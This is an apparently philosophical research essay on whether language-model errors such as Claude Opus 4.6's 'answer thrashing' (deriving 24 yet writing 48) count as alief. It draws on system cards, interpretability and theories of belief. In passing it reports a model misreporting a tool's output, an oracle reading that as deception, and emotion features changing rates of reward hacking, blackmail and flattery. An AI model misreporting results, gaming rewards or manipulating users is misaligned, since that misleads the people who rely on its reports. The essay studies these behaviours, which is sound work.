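*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a clear case of inability. The task was to write seven sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, so that the first matches the seventh, the second matches the sixth, and so on. Claude 4.7 understood this in its written reasoning but lost track of the counts as it revised. Another model passed by using a mechanical shortcut. Giving every sentence the same number of words, for example, would work. Claude wasn't following a famous text when it got the counts wrong, so this is the same problem as the sonnet.

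*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used a probe to read the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe could tell hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, which is roughly how often it would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls the 53-point difference a gap between what the model knows and what it does, but subtracting the two percentages isn't meaningful because they measure different things. The contrast is still striking, but it bears on whether researchers can find the right answer inside the network, not on whether the model can state it.

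Of these examples, the closest to alief concerns definitions of technical terms. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered standard definitions and asked models whether the altered versions were correct. One original describes backup parts that stay inoperative "until a failure occurs in a primary element", and the altered version omits "in a primary element". In 78 cases, both of the reasoning models tested accepted an altered definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. The paper suggests that models with broad knowledge fill in the missing words. In some answers, the model noted a possible problem in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

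Here the model seems to follow the familiar version in the same response in which it noticed the discrepancy. But a reader who knows the term might accept the shorter definition as good enough, so the model may have noticed the omission and judged it harmless. Asking the model first for the full definition, and whether each part is essential, would show whether it was breaking a standard it had just set.

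## Claude Opus 4.6 writing 48 after computing 24

In a training transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly corrects a wrong answer and then writes it again, a behaviour that does not appear in any of those studies. The transcript comes from the model's *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and the safety tests that preceded its release in February. Anthropic calls the behaviour "answer thrashing" and had already seen it in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

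### The transcript

The problem asked for the area of a triangle XYZ, and the model had reduced it to one equation:

−½S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model first wrote "S = 48" with a tick beside it and remarked that getting 48 was interesting. Then it did the multiplication explicitly, got 24 and wrote "Yes, S = 24." On the next line it gave 48 cm² as the final answer.

Claude then wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later "AAGGH. I keep writing 48. The answer is 48 cm²." It apologised, gave 48 again, and immediately corrected itself: "NO. The answer is 24 cm²." After another slip, it insisted on 24 in capital letters. Then it suggested that a demon had possessed it and proposed to accept 48 and move on. One line reads "I'll go with 48. Just kidding. 24. The answer is 48." Finally, it said it would put 48 in its response because "CLEARLY MY FINGERS ARE POSSESSED".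 The response repeats the multiplication, reaches S = 24, and gives the area as 48.

Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the correct value was sometimes only a line above the wrong one. The model could also write 24 as the answer, and did so more than once.

The words just before the number seem to affect whether the model wrote 24 or 48. It wrote 24 both times it spelled out the multiplication by −2, and 48 both times it began to state the triangle's area. After "the answer is", it sometimes wrote 24 and sometimes 48. This would fit a memorised answer attached to the problem's wording, but Anthropic cut the transcript in seven places, and the missing parts may not follow the pattern.

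The alternation alone doesn't require two conflicting states. During training, the software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one. Suppose 48 is four times as probable as 24 wherever the text calls for the answer, which is a log-odds of about 1.4. The model will then write 48 in about 80% of those places and 24 in the rest, which will look to a reader as if the model is changing its mind. Why 48 stayed so probable straight after a correct derivation is harder to explain, because the derivation should have moved the log-odds a long way towards 24.

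Repetition may partly explain why Claude kept writing 48, but it can't explain the first 48. Every complaint about writing 48 added another 48 to the text, and Schmied and colleagues found that a small model readily copied whichever option appeared most often in its prompt.

### A wrong label, and then something broader

Anthropic traces the first 48 to a mistake in the training data, which gave this problem's stored answer, called the label, as 48. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an attempt earns more reward if its final answer matches the label.

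A label like this rewards the final number regardless of the steps before it. No valid derivation leads to 48, so training could strengthen the link between this problem and that number without teaching any method for reaching it. Correctly labelled problems still rewarded sound algebra. Anthropic suggests that the result was a conflict between an answer the model had internalised and the reasoning it did while solving the problem.

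It often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but gives no count. It also doesn't report how many wrongly labelled problems the model handled without thrashing, so we can't tell how strong the effect of a wrong label is.

Anthropic's explanation changed with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which thrashed on variable names in code as well as on final answers. Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of that model's system card, describes the two published examples. In one, the model tries to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty", repeatedly produces "UseFieldNameByDefault", and writes "I literally cannot help myself". In the other, it keeps writing 81.0 milliwatts after working out that the answer is either 405 or 810. The second example is less like the triangle, because the model apparently hadn't settled on a right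 answer, and 81.0 is 810 with the decimal point moved.

### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic used two methods to study the internal activity of Opus 4.6. The first breaks that activity down into features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can match to something recognisable, such as a topic, a tone or a word the model is about to write.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affected one another and, in turn, the output. Researchers start from a token that the model wrote and trace back to the features that made it more likely. For the answer 48, the graph led back to a feature that Anthropic calls "say 48", which was already active in the problem statement, before the model had done any algebra. So the model had a route to 48 that bypassed the calculation, and the number didn't come only from a slip in multiplying −12 by −2.

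This evidence identifies the particular wrong answer and where it entered, so it is more specific than the evidence from Llama 3, where certain layers tracked the prior in general. But it covers one answer in one transcript, and features capture a network's activity only approximately, so a graph can leave out part of the cause. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether the model would write 24 with the feature switched off, or describe how 24 competed with 48.

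Another failure of the same model has a fuller explanation. A software tool returned 492 for a program whose correct output was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The attribution graph contained two routes. One ran from the tool's result and promoted 492. The other ran from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it used the tool, and had the stronger effect. Anthropic describes them as two mechanisms competing for influence over the same set of probabilities, which is the plain account of overrides with both influences located. The early answer was correct here, so an early answer that overrides later evidence isn't always a bad habit.

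The second method is an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. Researchers give it the activity at a single token, and it returns a short passage about what that activity seems to represent. For a token in the triangle problem, the passages included "Classic geometry problem recognition" and "the standard answer is 48".

Such passages can be right about the gist but unreliable about details, as an example that Anthropic published elsewhere shows. The source text was the first line of a rhyme, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The oracle correctly identified this as light verse and predicted that the next line would involve a rabbit. But it misquoted the line as "He saw a carrot and quickly grabbed it" and guessed that the text came from the internet of about 2015 to 2020.

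The number 48 is a detail in the oracle's answer, though the attribution graph also pointed to it. Anthropic built the oracle from an early version of Opus 4.6. If that version had already been trained on the triangle problem, the oracle could have identified the problem from the activity and supplied 48 from its own training. That would still suggest that the problem brings up 48 in a closely related model, but it wouldn't show that the activity itself contained the number.

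In the tool example, after the model wrote 491, the oracle described a response that was about to deceive the user. The graph had shown a prior calculation behind the choice of 491, and no deception. Anthropic concludes that the model associated its answer with deception after writing it. An oracle's description can therefore tell us something about how a model represents a situation without identifying what caused its output.

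### Panic and frustration

Gendler's typical alief has an affective part, and most of the earlier cases include nothing comparable. Anthropic found several emotion-related features active in thrashing episodes. One represents panic and anxiety. Another goes with self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, and was active in many of the episodes. A frustration feature was active in some.

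The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, leaving out spurious cases. That is much more often than thrashing occurred. Anthropic later put thrashing in Mythos Preview at roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% below the rate in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate for Opus 4.6 of

0.01% / 0.3 ≈ 0.03%

On these rough figures, the panic feature was active about 15 times as often as the model thrashed. Anthropic also found the feature active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Those episodes may have involved something like panic that didn't appear in the text, or the feature may respond to long, difficult reasoning in general, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which.

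The frustration feature has the same problem. It was active when Opus 4.6 was trying to evaluate an integral, I, and its algebra kept reducing to I = I. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and called this amazing, but it wasn't stuck writing a wrong answer.

Anthropic also measured the timing for Mythos Preview. It used probes built from stories in which characters feel particular emotions, and averaged the readings over 40 examples of thrashing. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse.

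This timing doesn't fit alief well. On the Skywalk, fear should come before or during the step back. The readings from Mythos Preview look more like the annoyance people feel when they say the wrong name. That annoyance comes after the slip, so it can't have caused it.

Negative emotion readings also appeared when a tool returned no output and Mythos Preview made 847 attempts to work around the problem. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, and the reading for "desperate" rose gradually. That episode involved no conflict between a habit and a rule, so negative readings during thrashing may reflect repeated failure of any kind.

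The probes measure more than the tone of the words. When researchers strengthen the patterns the probes detect, the model's behaviour and preferences shift in the direction of the emotion. But the probes also respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and Anthropic doesn't treat their readings as evidence for or against experience.

### The model's own comment

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances of it (separate runs of the same model) about its welfare. One said that in thrashing, something outside the model's reasoning overrides a computation, and described this as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". It added that if it had any experiences, this could plausibly be a bad one.

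That closely resembles a description of a conflict between belief and alief, but it is weak evidence of one. The instance had no memory of the training episode, so its comment was based on a description. Anthropic had shown some of the instances drafts of the system card, which may have contained Anthropic's account of the conflict. A model trained on many discussions of weakness of will can also produce a good paragraph about it without drawing on any knowledge of its own workings. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's perspective, a caveat that also appears in the model's output.

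### Later models and ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview usually recovered from thrashing and then gave the right answer or completed the task. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty result, such as a list with no items. The Opus 4.6 transcript, in which the wrong number still ends up in the response, may therefore be unusually bad, at least by the later model's standard.

The cards for the next Opus models describe behaviour that looks similar but is easier to explain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, includes a training transcript in which the model chooses which local host names some code should support. It declares its choice "FINAL", reopens the question, declares a different choice final, and swears. Early in training, such episodes were more common than in the model's predecessors, but they had declined by the end. Anthropic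 takes the decline to be genuine because it hadn't penalised the model for expressing uncertainty or frustration.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes an even longer case of wavering. The model had found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before committing to one. At one point it put the odds at "50-50", or perhaps 55 to 45.

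Opus 5 had reasons for both answers and couldn't choose between them. That is doubt, which Gendler rules out before she introduces alief. Opus 4.6 derived only 24 but still wrote 48. Counts of wavering can't separate the two cases, because they would include both a model torn between two good arguments and one that kept writing a number it had rejected. For Opus 5, Anthropic counted transcripts in which the model committed to an answer and then reversed it at least ten times. The share never exceeded 4% in Opus 5's training, compared with more than 10% early in Opus 4.8's.

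Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and didn't expect it to arise often outside training. It made a similar prediction for Mythos Preview. If wrong labels are the main cause, thrashing should be rare in ordinary use, since few users will send one of the mislabelled problems. Memorised sequences are a broader cause and could turn up in anyone's code.

Routine monitoring would probably miss thrashing in ordinary use. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic had an automated tool grade the emotional tone of about 40,000 conversations from its chat service and as many sessions from its coding product. At a rate of 0.01%, each sample would contain about four cases of thrashing. The tool hides very small groups of conversations to protect users' privacy, and it was set up to detect negative emotion, not a model writing a word it had just rejected. So we can say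 that thrashing is rare in ordinary use, but not that it never happens.

### How close this comes to alief

The triangle transcript is the closest match to alief so far, mainly because the error persisted. Reminders or a solved example removed many of the earlier errors, but Opus 4.6 kept reminding itself and still wrote 48. It had also derived and stated the correct result before making the error, whereas the models in the long conversations recalled their constraints at the end, after they had already broken them. The wrong answer was also always the same number, and that number's history in training is known.

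The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one transcript, which Anthropic selected to illustrate the behaviour. Nobody has published how many thrashing episodes include a correct derivation, or how many are more like the case where the model hadn't decided between 405 and 810. The 40 examples from Mythos Preview would be a good set to start counting from, but only their average emotional readings are public.

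The habit also has a different source than in the other cases. "Fonder" is familiar to anyone who knows the proverb, while 48 was familiar only to a model that had been rewarded for it. It could still be alief, because a response strengthened by reward is a learned habit. But we can't learn much from the transcript about why models misquote proverbs or tell people to walk to the car wash. The variable names in Mythos Preview make this difference matter somewhat less, because they suggest that a memorised sequence can have the same effect without being a rewarded final answer.

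It is harder to know whether 48 came from an association at all. A student who works out 24 but remembers that the answer book gives 48 has conflicting evidence, and might waver between the two answers without any alief. The oracle's phrase "the standard answer is 48" reads like a remembered fact of that kind. But the model never gave a remembered answer as a reason for 48, and wrote that the number was an accident.

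The model's description of its error as an accident may be weak evidence of the cause. Written reasoning needn't show all the computation behind an answer, and this model doesn't type with fingers. People write things like "I keep writing 48 by accident" about typing errors, and a feature linked to such admissions was active in many thrashing episodes. The model may have produced a likely human explanation for a mistake whose real cause never appeared in the text.

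Researchers could test the two readings by changing the lengths in the triangle problem so that the correct area is 30, while keeping the rest of the wording the same. A remembered fact about the original problem should stop influencing the answer once the model notes that the lengths are different. If the model noted the change, derived 30 and still wrote 48, an association with the wording would be the better explanation. Suppressing the "say 48" feature in the same runs would show whether the habit can be weakened without disrupting the algebra.

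## Whether alief explains these failures better than its rivals

If Claude Opus 4.6 had an alief about the triangle, it was in two states at once. It believed that the area was 24, and an automatic response to the problem's wording made it write 48. Five other explanations don't require two such states. A model may have missed the relevant fact, or assumed it was someone's mistake. It may have made a slip, as people do when habit takes over an action. It may have a single graded state in which the rule carries too little weight, or it may have no beliefs at all.

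Different errors can have different causes, so no single explanation has to cover all the errors, from proverbs to car washes. Choosing between the explanations depends on finding observations that would distinguish them.

### The model never registered the change

A model that gives the original answer to an altered puzzle may in effect have read the original puzzle. If so, it has no belief about the alteration, and its answer doesn't contradict anything it believes. Li, Yu and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that written reasoning draws a model's attention away from the requirements in the prompt.

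If the model has missed the change to a familiar question, it should leave the change out when it restates the question, and pointing out the change should correct its answer. Reminders corrected most of the errors in everyday scenarios like the car wash question. But this doesn't establish that the model had missed the condition, because repeating a condition also gives it more weight, which would help a model that had registered it weakly.

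Douglas and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing models with and without the instruction. The instruction affected most of their models, so models seem rarely to miss it completely on those tasks. A model could still register a word without registering its meaning, much as a reader can see "permanently" and not consider what it rules out.

This explanation fails whenever the model states the change, draws the right conclusion from it and then answers as if nothing had changed. Opus 4.6 derived 24 and wrote it down before answering 48, so it hadn't overlooked the result.

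### The model took the change for a mistake

In what Jang and colleagues call input distrust, the model answers the question it thinks the user meant, so its answer agrees with its belief.

If models make the error because they take the change to the puzzle for a typing mistake, they should make it more often when the change looks more like one. Changing one word should mislead them more often than adding a sentence. Spelling mistakes elsewhere in the prompt should also make the error more common, because a careless typist is more likely to have mistyped the puzzle too. Researchers could test this by giving models the same altered puzzle with and without spelling mistakes in the rest of the prompt.

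In Jang and colleagues' tests, many errors persisted even when the model was guaranteed that there were no typos. This counts against the typo explanation, although a model might not trust the guarantee. The explanation also doesn't fit the Python line that swaps `len` and `print` well, because nobody types that by accident. And it can't easily explain the triangle, where the model contradicted its own calculation rather than a user's wording. The model would have had to distrust its own arithmetic, and the published transcript shows no sign of that.

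### The model made a slip

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as an action that the person didn't intend. In one kind, the capture error, a more practised action takes over from a similar one that the person intended. In his example, someone who had recently been playing cards was counting photocopies and went from "10" to "Jack, Queen, King". James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes slips, in which a person carries out a good plan wrongly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. In his account, habits intrude most easily when the person's attention is elsewhere at the point where the familiar and intended actions diverge.

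The misquoted proverb has this structure, since both versions begin "Absence makes the heart grow" and differ only in the last word. The nearest published comparison for language models is cpldcpu's reference to the Einstellung effect, but a person under that effect chooses the wrong method, which Reason would class as a mistake.

Gendler's search for her absent wallet fits Norman's definition of a slip well, so slips and aliefs overlap. But a slip depends on a lapse of control, so it should stop once the person is watching for it. An alief can persist under full attention, as when a visitor to the Skywalk is thinking about little except the glass and still hesitates.

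The slip explanation predicts more errors when other demands come between the rule and the point where the rule and the familiar pattern call for different actions. It also predicts quick recovery afterwards. Both predictions have some support. Compliance fell as reasoning got longer in the tests by Fu and colleagues, and Claude Mythos Preview usually recovered from thrashing. A wrong answer that returns right after the model has rejected it is evidence against a slip, but it isn't decisive, because each repetition could be a new slip, as when someone calls a child by the wrong name twice in a row.

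A slip is also a departure from what someone intended. A person can report what they meant to do, but it is unclear what a model's intention would be apart from the text it produces. So calling these failures slips still raises the question of whether models have mental states, because it assumes an intention that the answer fails to carry out instead of a belief that the answer contradicts.

### One graded state with too little weight on the rule

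In the plain account of overrides, two influences act on one set of probabilities. This account becomes a rival to alief if the model has a single graded state behind its answers. In that case, the rule shifts the state, but not enough to change the answer. Douglas and colleagues' weighted blend is one published version of this idea, and the roughly constant shift in the car wash scores also fits it.

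Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that one state can be enough. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of survey experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about how probable something was and 13 about decisions that depended on it. If the model has a single degree of belief z about the case, each decision should follow from it:

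logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(z) is ln[z/(1 − z)], the log-odds of z. The number β sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α helps set how sure the model must be before it acts. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers correctly ordered the others in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Adding a second hidden quantity brought no detectable improvement.

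An alief looks like just such a second quantity, but the formula's fit doesn't rule one out, because α can differ from question to question and would absorb any habit that always pushes the answer to a question the same way. If β is 2 and α is 0, for example, the model tends to act once it is more than 50% sure. A habit that lowers α by 2 raises that threshold to 73%, and the formula fits as well as before.

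Weaker models in the study often had to be surer before accepting a bet than before making an equivalent decision worded differently. The strongest models barely showed this effect. It resembles the reluctance over the bottle labelled "not poison", since the wording changed while the stakes stayed the same, though risk aversion could also explain it. The formula with a single belief fit the effect easily. Since none of the tasks set a habit against a rule, the study doesn't show whether a single belief would be enough to explain cases where a habit overrides a rule.

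Every language model ends with one set of probabilities, whatever produced them, so a single quantity at the output can't show whether one state or several lay behind it. Likewise, a visitor to the Skywalk either steps forward or doesn't, and the step doesn't reveal how many states led to it. Showing more than one state in a model would require the separation test, which examines the inside of the network.

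#### Strength, stability and self-report

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a model holds a belief from how stable that belief is within a broader system of beliefs when the context shifts. This distinction makes the graded explanation a stronger rival to alief. A model could hold a rule strongly when asked about it directly but lose it when a famous phrase appears. It would then pass a knowledge check and fail the task without having any alief.

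The two explanations predict different results in unfamiliar contexts. If the model's belief is generally unstable, many kinds of distracting text should disrupt it, and the resulting errors should vary. If the cause is an alief, the familiar wording in particular should trigger the error, and the model should give the familiar answer.

What a model reports can also differ from what it does without habit being the cause. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, find that models behave as if probabilistic priorities guided their choices, but have only limited ability to report which attributes drove them. This is a good reason to distrust a model's explanation of why it recommended walking. It matters less when testing whether the model knows that a car wash needs a car, because that question is about the world and not the model's own workings.

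### No beliefs, and so nothing to split

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* contains the best-known argument that a bare language model has no beliefs. On Shanahan's account, a model that answers "Burundi" when asked which country lies south of Rwanda is really predicting which words are likely to come next, just as it does when it follows "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". Knowing that a word is likely to follow isn't the same as knowing that something is true. A system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world.

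On this view, "fonder" and "heavy" are two continuations with different probabilities, and it is a mistake to describe their competition as a conflict with belief. But Shanahan doesn't rule out beliefs for every system built on a language model, and he considers the word less misleading for systems that consult outside sources. Many current assistants search the web and run code, which brings them closer to that exception. Access to evidence isn't enough by itself, though, since Opus 4.6 reported 491 after its tool had returned 492.

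Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what training rewards with how the trained system works. Evolution rewarded reproduction, not truth, but people still track many truths because doing so helped them reproduce. A model could likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. This is a good reply to the claim that models couldn't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do.

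Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, offer more positive evidence. They cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7%. So a system trained purely to predict sequences can represent the situation the sequences describe. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this kind of evidence strong, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have stable dispositions to act, which most theories of belief require too.

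If models had nothing like beliefs, their answers to different questions about the same case should fit together only when the wording linked them. Smolin and Wilder's results count against the view that capable models have nothing like beliefs. A sceptic can accept these results and still reserve the word "belief" for systems that engage with the world as people do. The disagreement is then about the word, and the models' errors still need an explanation.

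### What would justify talk of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to do well on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use together, and treat each as a matter of degree. Accuracy alone isn't enough. In their earlier work, some probes identified true sentences more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", apparently because they had found something that only coincided with truth. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a state that tracks what most people in the West believe could also be coherent.

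To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and watch the model's behaviour. If they push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), the study that tested all four conditions, had its most encouraging results for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support the view that models have beliefs, on accounts that define a belief by what it does.

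In an override, the model fails to use its grasp of the rule to determine its answer, at least on that occasion. The condition requires only that a model tends to use the state, so a few overrides don't disqualify the state as a belief. But if the state never affected the answer when a famous phrase was present, we would have less reason to call it a belief about such cases.

The same conditions suggest how an alief should differ from a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein don't discuss alief, so the right-hand column below extends their scheme.

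| Condition | Belief in the rule | Alief towards the familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tracks whether the rule applies | Can persist when the answer is wrong |
| Coherence | Survives a change of wording | Changes with the wording |
| Uniformity | Works the same way across subjects | Tied to particular phrases or problems |
| Use | Affects answers generally | Affects answers when the trigger appears |

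A simple memorised association would fit the right-hand column too, so the profile can't prove that a state is an alief. It could still rule out an alief if the pull towards 48 persisted through every rewording of the triangle problem and weakened as evidence for 24 grew, because a belief would behave that way.

#### Believing in part

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) holds that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, so whether an internal state meets such conditions matters little to him. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil at seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. Someone with a mixed pattern is an in-between case, and there may be no plain answer to whether they have the belief.

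Conscious experience is part of his pattern, so a system with none could be at most an in-between believer. For such systems he proposes "belief*", which requires the behaviour but not the experience. A model has a belief* if it consistently gives the same answer when asked, relies on that answer elsewhere, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps to it unless new evidence appears.

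In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then reached cobalt by counting in the same response. He concludes that such a model probably has no belief* on the matter, rather than a belief that conflicts with a habit.

His view raises a serious problem for the triangle. A frightened visitor to the Skywalk says that the glass is safe, would bet on it and reasons from it. Trembling is the visitor's only deviation from the normal pattern, so the visitor still believes the glass is safe. Opus 4.6 deviated in its written answer, which is the central sign of what a model believes*. On that evidence, it was an in-between case of belief about 24, and alief requires a belief that the familiar response contradicts.

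One could reply that Schwitzgebel's dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, and that a habit of writing 48 might have interfered with the disposition to write 24 while leaving the others intact. Researchers could check by asking the model, during such an episode, whether the area is more than 30, or how many such triangles would cover 240 square centimetres. If it answered "no" and "ten" while still writing 48 as the area, it would show most of the pattern for believing* that the area is 24. If its answers fitted 48 instead, there would be no belief for an alief to contradict.

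#### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) uses "quasi-belief" to set aside the question of whether models really believe anything. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as believing it. This requires some consistency, but Chalmers thinks a consistent core is enough, even if the system is unstable elsewhere.

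Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the standard for quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires is too generous. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't seem to be just one of degree. The objection shows that even very simple systems can qualify. But the term is meant to apply this easily, so that researchers can ask whether an answer conflicts with the rest of a model's behaviour without first settling what a mind is.

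Chalmers's view raises a problem for the knowledge checks. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. If so, a check in a separate conversation tests a different quasi-agent from the one that made the error. Smolin and Wilder's results give some reason to take this seriously. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked the models for a probability more than once from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

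The worry is smaller for simple facts. Answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict those from another, and a model's answer to whether a car wash needs a car is unlikely to change between conversations. The worry is larger for conclusions the model has to work out, such as what an altered puzzle implies, where a correct answer within the same exchange is much better evidence than one from a separate conversation.

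### Alief without feeling

Gendler's account of alief supports the reading that feeling is optional. She describes aliefs as associative, automatic and arational (not dependent on reasons), but only typically laden with affect. She also thinks other animals have aliefs, so having one can't take much sophistication, but it might still take feeling, since many animals plausibly have feelings.

The best argument for requiring affect doesn't succeed as it stands, because affect isn't the only thing that can drive behaviour without help from a desire. The argument is that an alief is supposed to drive behaviour in this way, so something other than desire has to move the person to act, as fear does on the Skywalk. But in Gendler's search for her wallet, practice seems to be enough, and in a language model, training can raise the probability of a response directly.

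If we drop affect, however, alief is hard to distinguish from habit, which strengthens the complaint in *Against Alief* that the term is a new name for something familiar. If we also drop consciousness, only a link between how text looks and a response to it remains. That describes a large part of what a language model does, including correctly completing "Twinkle, twinkle". Quasi-alief is worth naming only where the model also has a state that responds to reasons and can conflict with it, so the case for quasi-alief depends on the case for quasi-belief.

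Models may also have a functional counterpart of feeling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to emotion representations in language models. The evidence is strongest for the use condition, because changing these representations changes how often models exploit flaws in their reward, use blackmail or flatter the user. There is partial support for coherence, uniformity isn't yet established, and accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions.

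That is enough to take functional affect seriously, but an alief needs the affect to be linked to the response. In the triangle case, nobody has shown that the panic features made the answer 48 more likely. If suppressing those features didn't change the rate of wrong answers, any alief behind that answer would lack affect, as in the search for the wallet.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common method for finding beliefs in a network, which is to list the functions that a belief performs and then look for an internal state that performs them. The same method would work for a functional alief. The list would include activation by appearances, a readied response and resistance to evidence, with affect optional. A state that fit this list would be enough to explain errors, but it would not meet Gendler's literal definition unless the model were conscious.

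### What alief would have to predict

The best argument for alief is that it explains why a wrong answer remains likely after the model has worked out the right one. Aliefs are associations that don't respond to evidence, so they could persist despite a correct derivation. The graded explanation describes the balance of probabilities but doesn't by itself explain why the derivation failed to shift it.

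The opposing argument is that "alief" adds nothing useful to a plainer description, in which training linked this problem to 48 and the link bypassed the calculation. That description is enough to predict the error. On present evidence this argument seems right, so "alief" is at most a reasonable label for such an error and not yet a better explanation of it.

Alief would become a better explanation if it predicted something that the plain description leaves open. One candidate is how the "say 48" feature responds to evidence. If the model is relying on a remembered fact about the answer, the feature should fade as the model accumulates reasons for 24. If an alief is responsible, the feature should stay as active as before, even if the growing support for 24 eventually outweighs it. The final answer would be 24 either way, so the difference would show only in the feature.

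Another candidate is that aliefs change more readily through practice than through argument. Repeated crossings may calm a visitor to the Skywalk when an engineer's report doesn't. The PaLM results on Memo Trap are faintly similar, since a solved example helped the larger models and a request to reason step by step didn't. A fair comparison would give a model the same information as an explanation and as a set of examples. If both weakened the familiar answer equally, it would no longer show the resistance to reasons that is the main ground for calling it an alief.
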